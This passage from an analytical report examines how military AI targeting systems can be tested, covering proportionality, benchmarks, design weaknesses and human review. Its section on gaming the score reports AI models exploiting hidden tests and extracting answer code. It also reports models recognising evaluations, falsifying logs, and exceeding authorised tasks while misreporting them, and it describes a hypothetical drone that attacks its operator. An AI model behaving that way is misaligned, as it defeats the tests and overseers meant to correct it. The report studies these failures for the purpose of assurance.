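Some researchers have concluded that the number is the wrong thing to assess. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by members of the same team, suggests looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. In the institute's article, the law professor Amichai Cohen proposes focusing on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. Cohen's proposal is easier to turn into a test, because a tester can check whether software displayed its casualty forecast, showed the forecast's uncertainty and passed the case to a lawyer, without deciding whether 80 deaths were too many.

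### What testers can check without an answer key

Testers can learn something about a system's judgement by checking whether its answers are consistent, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. Suppose a system rates 10 expected deaths as excessive for a given target. The tester then raises the forecast to 40 and changes nothing else. If the system now approves the strike, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which one to detect the error. The 2016 experiment relied on the same logic, since its designers expected that a more important goal or a smaller harm to rights would never make a plan less likely to pass.

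Consistency alone is a weak standard. A system that allows five deaths in a strike on an airbase and ten in a strike on a headquarters passes a consistency test, and so does one that allows 5,000 and 10,000.

Testers can go further where one option is plainly better than another. If a smaller bomb would destroy the same command post and kill fewer people, a system that recommends the larger one has made a mistake, however deaths should be weighed against military advantage. The duty of precaution consists largely of choices like this, so it is easier to test than proportionality.

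The case for testing is most persuasive when applied to targeting decisions. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) argues that asking whether AI can be trustworthy is less useful than asking whether a specific system, in a specific context, performs its task consistently with the law. To test distinction between civilian and military targets, he wants testers to give software thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of pickup trucks of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He accepts that no simple accuracy score can measure proportionality, so he would give a system simulated tactical problems. Testers would check whether it proposes a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives when these would spare a nearby school, and whether it recommends against a strike when the expected harm is excessive.

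Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations, so his employer has an interest in the conclusion. His argument is still convincing for distinction and the search for alternatives, because testers can usually establish which truck carried fighters or which option would kill fewer people. It is less convincing for the last check, because testers can mark a refusal as correct only if someone has already decided that the harm would be excessive, and the proportionality experiment suggests that another panel might decide otherwise.

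Developers can get round part of this problem by having commanders set limits in advance, for example no more than five expected civilian deaths for a given class of target. Testers can then check that the software respects the limit. This doesn't show that five was a lawful or decent number, and a fixed limit can't adjust when a particular target, such as a bridge, becomes more important. Another approach is to test only cases on which nearly all experts agree, such as levelling an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry. A system that fails these cases is plainly unfit, but a perfect score doesn't show how it would handle disputed ones.

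### Outcomes and reasons

Even if testers could tell a good decision from a bad one by its content, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a good decision is enough if a machine reaches it for the wrong reason, or for no reason.

In a hypothetical case, a militia runs a small command post in a house beside a clinic with about 40 patients and a red cross on its roof. A commander consults two targeting systems about striking the post, and both advise against it. System A forecasts that the blast would kill many of the patients and weighs this against the modest value of the post. System B has learned from its training data that analysts reject targets close to a red cross, and it does not estimate patient deaths. Then a sandstorm covers the red cross. The patients are still inside, and the intelligence file still lists them. System A again advises against the strike, but system B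 now recommends it.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, would judge both systems against soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that armed machines need only comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers commit violations out of fear, anger and revenge. A robot has no such emotions and no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.

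Suppose that soldiers would wrongly approve five in every 100 strikes beside marked clinics, while systems A and B approve none. Both systems meet Arkin's standard, which gives no reason to prefer system A. A larger test that included hidden emblems would show that system B is dangerous, and Arkin could reject it on outcomes alone. His standard works if the test contains the cases that matter, but no finite sample guarantees that it does. The standard also requires a count of violations by soldiers and by machines. Investigators can count attacks on marked clinics, but their count of disproportionate attacks depends on whose limit on civilian harm they apply.

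In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that whether a targeting decision is ethical depends on more than its outcome. They claim that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, and that a machine which always chose correctly would still not be acting for the right reasons, because it cannot act for moral reasons at all. They give the example of a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates but attacks only lawful targets. His record could match a conscientious soldier's, yet most people would be troubled by sending him to war.

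The storm shows that system B never spared the clinic for the sake of its patients. But the objection applies equally to system A, which processes a number without caring about anyone. Even if system A gave the right answer through a thousand further changes of fact, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would be no closer to accepting it. If they are right, no test can answer their objection, because it concerns what machines are, not how they behave.

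It is unclear how much weight the objection deserves. A commander who spares a clinic only because he fears a court martial has still complied with the law, and the patients would presumably prefer his restraint to a mistaken attack by a kinder officer. The objection is weaker against a decision-support system, provided the person who makes the decision actually weighs the lives at stake. It is strongest against handing the whole decision to a weapon, but even there a large reduction in civilian deaths could outweigh it.

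Testers can use part of this argument. Whatever system A cares about, if anything, its answer depends on the patients, while system B's depends on paint on a roof. Testers can discover this difference by changing one fact at a time. The difference matters because a system that responds to the relevant facts is more likely to behave well in untested conditions.

Callahan's proposals would help here. He recommends red teams, specialists who try to fool a system into violating the law before it enters service. A competent team would probably think of covering an emblem, but it would be less likely to think of every other accidental cue that system B might have picked up. Red teaming also would not settle harder versions of the case. If the house were the enemy's main headquarters, at least half of the officers who gave a number in the proportionality experiment would have accepted 40 civilian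 casualties. Someone would still have to decide whether to mark system A's refusal as good judgement or as an error.

### Language models and the law of war

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models, and they handle the lack of an answer key in different ways. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has models choose military actions in simulated conflicts and measures two things separately. The first is how often a model strikes purely civilian targets, where any figure above zero indicates a breach of the rule of distinction. The second is how often it strikes dual-use infrastructure, such as a power station that serves both a city and an army. A high rate of dual-use strikes doesn't count as a violation, because each strike would need its own assessment of proportionality and precautions. This division is sensible, and it means the study measures how often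 models choose dual-use strikes but doesn't judge whether those strikes are justified.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The legal dilemmas include human shields, cultural heritage sites, dual-use infrastructure and proportionality. Two specialists in military law annotated each scenario, and the compliance score is the share of legally constrained choices in which the model recommended a lawful action. The leading closed models mostly recommended lawful actions. Small models that could run on battlefield hardware recommended unlawful ones in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. Making models reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

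A few debatable labels can't explain a failure rate near 70 per cent, so the warning about small models is credible. Scores near the top are harder to interpret. If a model's answers differ from the answer key in one case in ten, those answers may be wrong, or they may match the views of experts who weren't consulted. Two annotators can't show how a larger group would divide. Li and colleagues also used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to resolve conflicts between historical sources before human experts reviewed the scenarios, so the facts are not entirely independent of AI.

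*WARBENCH* also measures how often a model names the legal constraint that applies, separately from whether it complies. This is relevant to the dispute about reasons because a model that refuses to bomb a museum without mentioning its protected status may be reacting to the word "museum", much as system B reacted to the red cross. If the model does mention that status, there is better evidence that it refused for that reason. The evidence is not conclusive, because the reasoning a language model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

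### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

The most ambitious attempt to quantify these questions is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to cope with it, and does not build weapons. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

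Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that ASIMOV has two phases and lasts 24 months, which would take it to about the end of 2026. DARPA's official programme page, *ASIMOV*, gives aims but no results. The most detailed recent work that seems to come from the programme is a benchmark published in May in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The team includes researchers from Kitware and from the simulation company Duality AI, which had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

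*REBAR* starts from the Pentagon's five principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues break these down into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written scenario into a simulation file, and other software generates thousands of variations with different weather, satellite navigation quality and numbers of bystanders.

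Each recorded item has a difficulty rating. In the published example, for detecting vehicles, the rating runs from 10 to 100 and is the lowest of four separate ratings, for rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the time from solar noon. A flight in the worst rain and fog, eight hours from noon, rates only 10 if the drone flies at the lowest altitude. This cautious rule stops a drone from earning a high score on a task that one favourable condition may have made easy.

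The method for combining results is less cautious. Suppose a drone passes three tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. Its score for that run is 30, the lowest difficulty among the tasks it passed, with a confidence of 100 per cent. On the next run it fails the easiest task. That task drops out, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67 per cent. Averaged over both runs, its readiness score is 40 and its confidence is 83 per cent. If it had passed every task on both runs, its readiness score would have been 30. Diller and colleagues defend this scoring because it tracks successes and failures separately. That is reasonable if everyone reads both numbers, but a commander who saw only the readiness score would prefer this drone to one that had passed every task.

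The larger doubt is about what "ethical difficulty" measures. In the vehicle example, it measures how hard the vehicle is to see. Visibility matters ethically, because a drone that cannot tell a truck from a bus cannot comply with the principle of distinction, and the simulator provides each vehicle's exact position. But the experts' disagreement over proportionality did not come from poor visibility. The table would assign the lowest possible difficulty to a clear noon flight over a headquarters with 60 civilians next door. The demonstration mission did not involve the decision to attack either. A small drone searched an area for objects such as a mobile radar and reported what it found.

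More elaborate mathematics does not supply the missing ethical judgement. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) offers a way to derive the weights for combining several ethical attributes into one decision, but its example assumes that the weapon can already score proportionality reliably. *REBAR* leaves the judgement to its users, who can adjust the difficulty tables to suit a mission. Two test centres that disagreed about how much difficulty a bystander adds could therefore give the same drone different readiness scores for the same flights.

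## Design weaknesses that remain when the system works as built

Even if both test centres used the same difficulty tables and a targeting system scored highly at each, the system could cause an unlawful attack without any part of it breaking down. Its developers may have trained it towards the wrong goal or on misleading data, and testers who rely on the same goal and data will not notice.

### Flaws and design weaknesses

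A flaw is a departure from the specification, which engineers can in principle find and correct. In 2007, six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications at the international date line. Part of the code apparently could not handle the change of date, according to Wood's *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023). The failure was unintended, and engineers fixed the problem quickly.

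A design weakness is a flaw in how people specified, trained or integrated a system that can cause wrongful outcomes while the system works as built. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, covers similar hazards, which arise without any malfunction. It attributes them to a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the specification is incomplete or the technology performs too poorly in some conditions. The insufficiency does harm only when a triggering condition occurs. For example, automatic brakes with no broken part may fail to stop a car for a pale lorry because the camera cannot distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. In war, an enemy can also deliberately create such conditions.

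The line between a flaw and a design weakness is sometimes debatable. If the F-22's specification never mentioned the date line, the aircraft's failure there was arguably a design weakness. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Correcting the code fixes a flaw, and a test against the specification can confirm the repair. A design weakness may require a new specification, new data or new tests, and a test against the old specification can't reveal it.

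### A label that stands in for "lawful target"

No sensor records whether a building is a lawful target, so developers train software on something they can record, such as which buildings analysts marked as targets in earlier operations. The software then learns to predict what analysts marked, which is only a proxy for what the law allowed them to attack.

Suppose the archive holds 10,000 buildings. Analysts marked 1,000 of them as military, but 50 of those were civilian. Software that copies every mark scores 100 per cent, while software that classifies every building correctly disagrees with the archive 50 times and scores 99.5 per cent. A force that chooses by score will buy the software that nominates those 50 civilian buildings as targets.

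Making the software more capable does not solve this. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines alignment as ensuring that systems pursue the objectives people intended. It points out that if a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, greater capability may only make it better at finding them.

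Targeting software trained on analysts' past decisions uses them as a proxy for what the law permits, and that proxy can fail in a new war. If a country's police fight alongside its army, analysts may lawfully mark police stations as targets. Software trained on those decisions could still nominate police stations in a later war in which the police only direct traffic. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a book review by a US Army lawyer, adds that a commander's intent may change every day and that one phone call can amount to a new directive. Labels fixed during training can't reflect these later changes.

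Developers can also mistakenly reward results that only look good. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to the viewers like a successful grasp. Similarly, if a language model wrote the case for each target nomination and was rewarded whenever an analyst approved, it could increase its reward by writing more persuasively, even if its targets were no better.

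The best-known example of a badly chosen reward is a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying air defences and killed the operator who could veto its strikes. When told not to attack the operator, it destroyed the control tower instead. In June 2023, news outlets reported that this had happened in an Air Force simulation, but the Air Force denied running one and Hamilton said the scenario was hypothetical. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it shows why it helps to read the scoring rule. The drone gained points from strikes and lost the chance of points with every veto. Banning attacks on the operator closes one loophole but doesn't change that rule.

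Reviewers can examine an objective this way before any testing. They write down what each label or reward literally records, who assigned it and what that person knew, then look for cases where it would differ from the law. They can also reinvestigate a sample of labels. In the archive above, 5 per cent of the target labels were wrong, so a random sample of 100 of them would include at least one wrong label more than 99 per cent of the time. Reinvestigating labels requires independent information about each building, which is hard to get.

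### Shortcuts in the training data

Even with correct labels, software may learn a different rule from the one its developers intended. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that just happens to coincide with the target in the training data. CNAS gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to cross an obstacle course and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The agent reached the coin every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge.

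Suppose developers train software on 1,000 images of rocket launchers, 900 of them on dirt tracks, and 1,000 images of water tankers, 900 of them on paved roads. The software could be right 90 per cent of the time by calling every vehicle on dirt a launcher and every vehicle on a paved road a tanker, while ignoring the vehicles themselves. It would do about as well on new test images from the same source. In a war where the proportions were reversed, it would be right 10 per cent of the time.

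Repeated testing can make this worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each round of tuning improves its performance there but may worsen it in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical terrain. This problem, called overfitting, is well known throughout machine learning.

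An audit of the training data could find the problem with the dirt tracks before anyone ran the software. Auditors would count how often each label coincides with a particular terrain, sensor, season or time of day. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes a "data readiness level" that would reveal such gaps. A drone trained only on summer images would rate low for winter operations, and its developers would have to collect winter images or disclose the limit.

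Testers can follow up by editing images, for example by moving a launcher from a track to a car park, or by deleting it and leaving the track empty. If the software still reports a launcher on the empty track, it has been recognising the track. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, can give a similar clue. But testers, like red teams, will miss cues that nobody thinks of.

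### Confident answers in unfamiliar conditions

A classifier usually attaches a percentage to its answer, and operators may trust a high one too readily. Many classifiers calculate it with the softmax formula. The network gives each class a raw score, s, then divides e^s for that class by the sum of e^s for all the classes, so the percentages always add up to 100.

Suppose a network can classify objects only as launchers, tankers or bare ground. Given an image of an irrigation pump, it produces raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 for the three classes. The formula turns these into a 98 per cent rating for "launcher". If the pump looked less like all three and every raw score fell by five, the rating would still be 98 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The rating means the pump looks much more like a launcher than like a tanker or bare ground, but an operator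 will probably read it as a 98 per cent chance that the object is a launcher.

In a test, the operator may be right to read the classifier's confidence as the chance that its answer is correct. Developers can calibrate a classifier so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. But they calibrate it on particular cases, and in different conditions, such as a valley full of pumps, the screen may keep showing 98 per cent while half the answers are wrong.

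Distribution shift makes such cases routine in war. The Lieber Institute review concludes that military datasets will almost always be stale, because a war in the South China Sea would look different from the one in Ukraine, and would also look different in 15 years than in three. This worry is reasonable for vehicles and buildings that an enemy can alter quickly, but too pessimistic for objects that change slowly, such as large warships.

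Testers can look for this weakness by showing a classifier objects that belong to none of its classes and checking whether its confidence drops. Developers can also add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, and Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could detect when a situation is beyond its competence and hand the decision to a person. Both measures help, but testers have to try them on kinds of unfamiliar input that the developers didn't prepare for, because a detector that has learned to reject irrigation pumps may still accept a fairground ride.

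### Recommendations without visible grounds

Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, but a neural network's output comes from the combined effect of learned numbers, as many as trillions in the largest models. CNAS notes that nobody can predict a network's behaviour just by inspecting its code. Most tests check only whether an answer is right, so a network can pass them for reasons nobody knows.

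Though not an error in itself, this opacity becomes dangerous in combat because attackers have a duty to verify their targets, and an analyst who doesn't know why the software nominated a house cannot easily check the nomination. The Lieber Institute review mentions circular reporting, in which several reports repeat a single source. Suppose software nominates a house because of three reports that all come from one informant with a grudge. An analyst may discover this by reading the reports, but can't if the software shows only "weapons store, 94 per cent". If a strike then kills a family, investigators who can't find the cause of the faulty nomination won't know which other nominations have the same defect.

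Testers can check whether the sources a system cites for nominating a target actually influenced the nomination. For a sample of nominations, they remove one cited source and run the software again. If the software cited an intercepted call but nominates the same target without it, the explanation is suspect, unless the remaining evidence was sufficient by itself.

Browne and Bailey would allow an opaque system into service only if it had other safeguards or if leaders knowingly waived the requirement for explainability. They also say that unexplained intelligence is inherently untrustworthy. This goes too far, since a narrow ship detector could earn trust through a long record of independently checked results. Explanations matter most where such checks are slow or impossible, as they often are when a system judges what a building is secretly used for.

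### Gaming the score and recognising the test

The robotic arm earned its reward without doing its task. Large language models can go further because they can reason about who is grading them and how. Most public evidence on this comes from tests of general-purpose models outside the military.

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one software task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

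| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same testing. Military testers would have a similar problem if software found a mock launcher by reading a file name that range staff had left in the data. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

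A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research in collaboration with OpenAI, compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the run was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model and that this increase occurred in alignment tests. In capability tests, this awareness stayed at zero, although broader reasoning about grading and oversight rose in both kinds of test.

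A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results. Apollo Research's counterfactual tests showed that reasoning about being evaluated caused o3 to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Special training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent but also raised its rate of explicit evaluation awareness from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the test.

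These figures warrant caution. Apollo Research designed situations in which misbehaviour would help a model achieve a goal. Models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed correctly. But the percentages cover only awareness that models expressed in their written reasoning, so the true rates of awareness could be higher.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give an example of a good test result that is hard to interpret. In a test of whether a model would falsify a log, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent late in the training run to 0.7 per cent in the released o3. Written reasoning about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about grading and oversight. The researchers are still looking for a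 way to distinguish the two.

Tests can still catch serious problems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at completing complex tasks, so a test that measured only task completion would presumably have favoured it over its predecessor.

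METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. If METR is right, a clean record becomes harder to interpret as models improve.

A model may recognise a test by cues that a real operation lacks, and behave differently in the operation. In a hypothetical case, a planning model might recognise an exercise from its invented place names and tidy data and add careful warnings about civilians, but leave them out in a war. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a related concern. If a model behaves well because it expects monitoring, it might behave worse where sensitive data make logging seem unlikely, and a classified network could give that impression.

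Researchers can investigate evaluation awareness by changing what a model believes about a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used two versions of the same set of questions. In one, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and in the other, that a low score would. Over the training run, evaluation awareness rose only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Researchers can also intervene inside a model. CNAS reports that when Anthropic inhibited the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model was more prone to misbehave.

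### What carries over to narrow target classifiers

A narrow target classifier takes an image and returns a label. It doesn't reason about examiners or plan to deceive them, so the figures on evaluation awareness don't apply to it. It may still perform differently on a test range, for instance because it relies on the fresh concrete under every mock launcher there. A data audit can find this kind of shortcut.

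Bad labels, shortcuts, misplaced confidence and opacity all affect narrow classifiers. CNAS notes that the robotic arm and the coin-seeking agent failed to do what their developers intended, although neither had any concept of deception. Gaming also affects narrow classifiers in a weaker form, because developers who keep adjusting a classifier to one benchmark can raise its score without making it more useful in the field.

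The evidence on evaluation awareness is more relevant to the language models in Maven and to capabilities such as Agent Network. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will adopt such agents over the next few years. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that a model with memory, tools or reason to suspect it is being tested may behave differently from the same model without them.

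Even for these systems, the civilian experiments don't show how often misbehaviour would occur in targeting. The think tank CNAS says there has been little research on whether military settings affect the rate, but suspects they may increase it, partly because war produces unfamiliar situations. Developers have also trained commercial models to be honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and force, but only with authorisation. Teaching a model to do these things only when authorised is harder than teaching it always to refuse.

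### Alignment as a readiness criterion

The Pentagon has long graded new technology on a readiness scale from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has proved itself in operations. Browne and Bailey, who work for the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI, because an AI prototype can succeed in a field demonstration and still fail on the next unfamiliar input. They propose assessing AI against five further criteria: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. An aligned system's objectives and behaviour match the commander's goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement. A loitering munition, for example, would have to respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. A low alignment rating could keep a system out of service.

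Such a criterion would draw attention to misalignment, a risk that accuracy figures leave out. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) argues that misalignment may conflict with the existing defence assurance principles that a system performs its function reliably and that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by CNAS, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Browne and Bailey's proposal would at least require officials to record how imperfect they believed a system's alignment to be.

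It is hard to decide whether a system has met the criterion. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and suggest that a system could pass if extensive testing showed that it didn't violate certain constraints. But people worry about wrong objectives because a system can have one and still behave correctly in tests, so using more tests to certify alignment is partly circular.

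A calculation shows how much the circularity matters. Suppose officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that a system has the right objective, and that a system with the right objective always passes. If a system with a wrong objective would also pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 81 per cent. If it would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises their confidence to 98 per cent. The officials therefore need a separate estimate of how often a system with a wrong objective would fail.

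Adding tests of the same kind does little to help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the Pentagon lacks standardised, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. Such benchmarks would help find ordinary errors, but a system that passes one test because its errors match mistaken labels in the answer key will pass every other test that uses the same key.

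A badly designed criterion could do harm. Some models write out their intention to deceive before they act, and monitors can catch this. CNAS warns that if the government penalises models for such reasoning, developers may train them to hide it. Wood made a similar point about people in 2023, arguing that if the public punishes weapons developers for every setback, their teams will hide errors rather than reduce them. Officials would do better to reward developers who disclose and explain bad results.

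Khlaaf and West argue that the language of "AI safety" organisations displaces established safety engineering, and a single alignment grade on a form could well have the same effect. The criterion would be more useful if it required developers to submit evidence from sources other than the system's own answers, such as a review of the objective or an audit of the labels. CNAS also wants developers to give verifiable accounts of how they trained a model, using cryptographic methods that protect their trade secrets.

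Another of CNAS's recommendations avoids the circularity by assuming that the model is misaligned. A red team gets the same access the model would have, such as to email or code repositories, and tries to cause harm without being stopped. The result depends on the controls around the model, so the model can't improve it by behaving well during testing. For software that only recommends targets, the most important control is usually the person who approves each target, so a red team would need to measure how many wrongful targets that person approves.

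## Whether human approval of targets works as a safeguard

An officer who approves targets is a component of the fielded system, like its sensors and software. A force that relies on the officer to stop wrongful attacks needs evidence of how often the officer does so. Such evidence is scarce. According to *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference session in Seoul, many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether the person will.

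### What a reviewer needs

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the conditions that the philosopher Peter Asaro set out in 2012 for a legitimate decision to kill. The person who verifies the target needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Beyond Asaro's conditions, a person who is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes needs some information from outside the system and the freedom to refuse approval.

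Independent information matters most, because the other conditions achieve little without it. If software nominates a warehouse based on a database entry, and the reviewer's screen shows the same entry, the reviewer can confirm only that the software read it correctly. The strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war seems to have involved this problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. An optional step called target vetting checks the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

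Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also mentioned cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so these details rest on the officials' accounts.

To judge targets competently, an analyst needs to know how the software tends to err as well as how the enemy operates. An analyst who knows that a launcher detector confuses launchers with irrigation pumps will check for pumps. Officers also need to be able to refuse a target in practice. If an officer can approve a target with one click but has to justify each refusal to an impatient superior, approving is easier than refusing, even if the officer has formal authority to refuse. Inspectors can look for this pressure by counting refusals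 and asking what happened to the people who made them.

A poor review process also weakens accountability. Devitt argues that people who have lost awareness of a situation and the ability to act on it are not morally responsible for the outcome, even if the organisation blames them. If such reviewers approve a wrong target, the force has failed to prevent the error and has no one who can properly answer for it.

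### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described something like an error of omission at Minab. They said some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because staff can expect warnings that the software was not designed to give.

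The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

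The largest experiment on these biases in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). It involved 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only city dwellers.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still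 in testing, and whether the advice was right. In control rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

People's tendency to switch after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave reviewers more likely to overtrust AI advice than no course at all.

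That conclusion is tentative because the study did not randomly assign people's AI background, and the index explained little of the variation in switching. Switching also isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice.

People were more likely to switch when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", even though this description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, which the experimenters had set separately. A commander who tells reviewers that targeting software has passed its tests may therefore weaken the human check on it.

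### Do trained officers do better?

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

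Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The estimates for trials with wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets' advantage is encouraging and may come from their training, but the comparison can't show that, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and took the survey three years later.

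The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with their first answer. Cadets who kept a correct answer in those rounds had not rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

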